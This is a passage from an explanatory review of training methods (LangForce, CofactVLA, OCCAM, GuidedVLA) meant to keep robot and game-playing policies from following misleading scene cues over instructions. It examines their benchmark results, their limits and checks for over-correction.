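−0.95 ln 0.95 − 0.05 ln 0.05 = 0.20.

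With ten equally likely instructions, it is ln 10, or 2.30. LIBERO-Goal, in which ten tasks share a scene, is close to the second case. Lian and colleagues' policy scored 9.8% there without instructions and 97.4% with them.

LangForce adds a term to the training objective that rewards actions for depending on the instruction. In theory, the term is

ln(π(a | v, ℓ) / p(a | v)),

where v is what the robot sees and ℓ is the instruction. The top of the fraction is the probability of action a given both, and the bottom is its probability given the scene alone. Suppose a bowl could go in a drawer or on a stove. From the picture alone, the policy reaches for the drawer with a probability of 0.50, and when told to use the drawer it does so with a probability of 0.95. The reward is ln(0.95/0.50), or 0.64. If the policy would have reached for the drawer with a probability of 0.95 anyway, the reward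 is zero.

LangForce estimates the two probabilities by running the network on two versions of its input. Both include 64 trainable tokens that collect the information needed for the movement, and each token can use only what comes before it. The tokens come before the instruction in one version, so they can use only the images, and after it in the other, so they can use both. The robot runs only the second version during deployment, so the method adds no computation at that stage.

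The term that LangForce trains on differs from the theory. It rewards the network when the movement tokens help to predict the instruction, but those tokens come from the version given only the images. In principle, they can't contain any information about the instruction that isn't already in the images. The term may therefore work partly by giving the network continued practice with language. That would fit the paper's example of a maths problem, which the LangForce model could still solve after robot training, while the ordinary policy produced gibberish.

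Whatever the mechanism, LangForce raised success from 55.2% to 66.5% on SimplerEnv, a simulator that looks different from the training recordings. Adding only the movement tokens gave 57.5%, so most of the gain came from the two-version training. On a real arm that had to pick out one of four vegetables, the policy succeeded in 97 of 120 trials with LangForce, compared with 71 without it.

The developer has to know that the instruction should determine the goal, but doesn't have to identify the features of the scene that mislead the policy. Lian and colleagues report no loss on ordinary tasks. They also tested a block of a colour missing from training, which the policy put in the box in 9 of 30 trials, compared with 2 of 30 for its own baseline and 7 of 30 for π0.5. This tests a new target rather than a new misleading cue, and the margin over π0.5 is small enough to be chance. LangForce can't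 recover information that the recordings lack. If every scene has exactly one instruction, no training objective can distinguish following the instruction from following the scene, so the paper recommends collecting more scenes with several possible tasks.

### Removing the effect of the scene alone

*CofactVLA* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also compares a policy's behaviour with and without the instruction, but uses the comparison to correct the policy's movements. Counterfactual action guidance, from Fang and colleagues, amplifies the whole difference between the two behaviours, while CofactVLA amplifies only the part perpendicular to what the policy would do without an instruction.

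Suppose the milk is 10 cm to the robot's left and the butter is 10 cm straight ahead. Without an instruction, the policy moves 10 cm left. When asked for the butter, it moves 4 cm left and 6 cm ahead. The leftward part matches the movement it makes without an instruction, so CofactVLA treats the forward part as the instruction's contribution. The corrected movement is

v′ = v + γu,

where v is the original movement and u is its forward part. With γ = 2, the value the team chose, the result is 4 cm left and 18 cm ahead. The actual method applies this to the update v at each step as the policy refines its movement from noise, so these distances only illustrate the geometry.

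The paper describes the correction as removing the bias from the scene, but the 4 cm to the left remains. The correction only enlarges the part of the movement at right angles to it. If the butter is on the opposite side from the milk and the instruction merely shortens the movement to the left, there is no such part and the correction does nothing. Real movements involve many joints over several time steps, so exact alignment is unlikely, but the method should be weakest when the instruction and the scene push the movement in opposite directions.

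A second correction adjusts features inside the network. It finds combinations of features that vary more when the instruction is missing and reduces their values by 15%, on the assumption that they carry the scene's bias.

On a real robot arm, Zhang and colleagues ran 100 trials of each of four tasks. In familiar scenes, success rose from 71.0% with π0.5 to 90.8% with CofactVLA. In unfamiliar scenes, such as a table with a chequered pattern, it rose from 23.5% to 75.8%. The much larger gain in unfamiliar scenes makes this the strongest evidence among the robot methods for resistance to cues absent from training, though it comes from only one arm and four simple tasks.

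The evidence from simulation is weaker. CofactVLA scored 69.1% on LIBERO-Plus, which alters familiar tasks, but the comparison leaves out π0.5, the policy CofactVLA modifies, so the gain from the corrections is unknown. Neither LIBERO nor LIBERO-Plus tests the conflict the method is meant to address, in which a familiar scene is paired with an instruction for a different task.

On ordinary LIBERO tasks, success rose from 97.0% to 98.5%. Counterfactual action guidance scored 97.5% in the same comparison, although another team had found that it reduced success on such tasks by nine points. The developer has to know which input should determine the goal, and has to choose the strength of both corrections. Raising γ to 3 or the feature reduction to 20% lowered success.

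### Hiding everything except the objects

Developers can also restrict the network's input. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) did this for Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, using a method named OCCAM. A detector draws a box around each object, and OCCAM blanks out the rest of the screen before the agent sees it. The simplest version keeps each object's appearance. Others replace the objects with plain boxes, boxes shaded by type, or a separate layer for each type.

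The team trained agents on normal Pong, then gave them the earlier test in which the opponent stands still as the ball approaches the agent. All the agents received both the local cue (the opponent's paddle) and the global state (the ball's position). A score of 21 is a perfect win and −21 is a total loss.

| What the agent received | Normal game | Opponent stands still | Opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
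| Whole screen in grey | 21 | −4.4 | Not reported |
| Objects with their appearance | 21 | 20.0 | 21 |
| Plain boxes | 21 | 11.3 | 21 |
| Boxes shaded by type | 21 | 8.3 | 21 |
| One layer for each type | 21 | 12.4 | 21 |
| List of object positions | 21 | −21.0 | −20.9 |

The normal scores are identical, so a developer who tested only the normal game could not have chosen between these inputs. The result is also odd, because OCCAM removed the background but kept the objects, including the opponent's paddle, which was the misleading cue. Blüml and colleagues suggest that image networks favour nearby patterns, which would help the agent use the ball as it approaches its own paddle. But the agent with the grey screen used the same kind of network. Removing the background may have made the ball easier to extract, which would fit the research on availability, but the study didn't measure that.

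The agent given a list of positions did worst, although such agents had coped best on average across a wider set of games. The list gives the exact positions of both ball and paddle, so the misleading cue is as easy to use as the right one. Results varied widely between runs for several of the masked versions, and the team trained only three agents of each kind.

OCCAM doesn't require anyone to identify the misleading cue, but someone has to decide what counts as an object. In Ms. Pac-Man, removing the maze walls did no harm, and agents that saw objects with their appearance scored 5,880, compared with 3,174 for agents that saw the whole screen. In Riverraid, a game about flying up a river, the masks erased the river banks. The masked agents still scored about 8,000 in the ordinary game because they could learn the course by playing it, so that score didn't reveal the problem with removing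 the banks. On a changed course, they scored between 2,705 and 2,932, while the agent that could see the banks scored 6,689.

### Telling the network where to look

A developer can reward the network for using the right part of the input instead of deleting part of it. ReViP uses an outside assessment of the task to adjust a robot policy's visual features. In *GuidedVLA*, Jia, Yang and colleagues add supervision to the attention heads, the separate units that the movement-generating part of a policy uses to get information from the image and instruction.

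GuidedVLA trains some attention heads to attend to the object that the robot needs. A mask marks the object's place in the image, and the training loss includes a penalty of −ln m, where m is the share of attention that falls inside the mask. Before this training, π0 put 8.1% of its attention there, for a penalty of 2.51. GuidedVLA put 84.0% there, which lowers the penalty to 0.17. Other heads learn to identify the current stage of the task, such as picking or placing, and a third group receives only depth information. The new heads start with no influence on the policy and gain it gradually, so training begins from the original behaviour.

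The developer must identify and label the objects and stages that matter. Other models produce most of the labels, and people correct the mistakes. Fifty recordings take about 4 minutes this way, compared with 43.5 minutes by hand. The paper notes that the method still depends on someone choosing the right factors, which is difficult for tasks without clear stages.

On LIBERO-Plus, GuidedVLA's supervision raised π0's success from 68.2% to 75.4%. Success rose by about ten points or more with altered cameras, starting positions and layouts, but fell slightly with reworded instructions, from 63.1% to 62.6%. The lack of improvement there is unsurprising because none of the added heads deals with wording. The CofactVLA paper reports only 53.6% for π0 on the same benchmark. This 14.6-point gap between the two papers' scores for the same policy is about twice GuidedVLA's gain, so their published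 totals are not a sound basis for ranking the methods.

The real-robot tests covered six tasks on two machines, with 120 trials in each cell.

| Conditions | Base policy | GuidedVLA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 55.8% | 75.8% | 20.0 points |
| Distracting objects added | 44.2% | 67.5% | 23.3 points |
| Lighting changed | 57.5% | 79.2% | 21.7 points |

GuidedVLA outperformed the base policy by almost the same amount whether or not the test included cues absent from training. Its advantage was 3.3 points larger with distracting objects, which is well within the margin of error. The new lighting didn't harm the base policy at all, so that test can't measure resistance to it. These results are good evidence that supervision makes a policy more capable, but only weakly suggest that it makes a policy less easily distracted.

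### When an agent learns to distrust a useful cue

A training method can pass every conflict test by teaching the agent to ignore the local cue. For the robot choosing between two doors, the correct weights are 1.39 for the lamp, which is 80% reliable, and 4.60 for the plan, which is 99% reliable. The logistic model gives the following predictions for a robot with those weights and for two other robots.

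| Robot | Lamp's weight | Follows the plan in a conflict | Follows the lamp when the plan marks no door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs both correctly | 1.39 | 96% | 80% |
| Ignores the lamp | 0 | 99% | 50% |
| Avoids the lit door | −1.39 | 99.7% | 20% |

A benchmark made up only of conflicts would rank these robots in exactly the wrong order. Training in which the lamp was wrong more than half the time might produce the last robot, since it could then use the lamp as a sign of where not to go. Even a sensible mix of cases can produce the second robot. Like the model in the two-feature example, a robot that never encounters a missing or outdated plan has no reason to keep using the local cue.

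Training therefore needs cases where the verified source is unavailable or out of date, as well as cases where the local cue is wrong. Minimax regret training can supply both if the simulator includes them. A robot that ignored the lamp would have high regret whenever the plan was blank, so the adversary would bring those levels back. If the simulator always provides a perfect plan, the adversary can't expose this failure.

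Training may have over-corrected Qwen3-30B, which adopted fewer false search results afterwards but also became less accurate when the results were correct. Airline pilots improved after exposure to conflicts between what they felt and what the indicator showed, but nobody tested whether they would then ignore a correct feeling when the indicator had failed.

Four tests would reveal the problem, and each needs a comparison with the agent before the new training:

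- Give the agent the local cue alone. Its accuracy should stay close to the cue's reliability.
- Make the local cue right and the global source visibly faulty, for example with an old date on the plan. The agent should switch to the local cue.
- Give an instruction that leaves the details to the scene, such as "clear the table". A policy trained to discount the scene may do worse at this.
- Damage the source that training favoured. When Jia and colleagues replaced GuidedVLA's depth information with noise, success on altered layouts was 15.6%, compared with 76.7% with true depth. The original π0 scored 69.6% on altered layouts without any depth information, so the supervised policy may have exchanged one dependence for another.

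For robots with cameras, *Embodied Interpretability* describes a further check that covers parts of the image, measures how much the predicted movement changes, and calculates the share of the total influence that comes from irrelevant regions. A low share is reassuring only if the relevant regions still have a strong effect, because a policy that has stopped using the scene may not respond to either. Like other removal tests, this check can't replace conflict trials.
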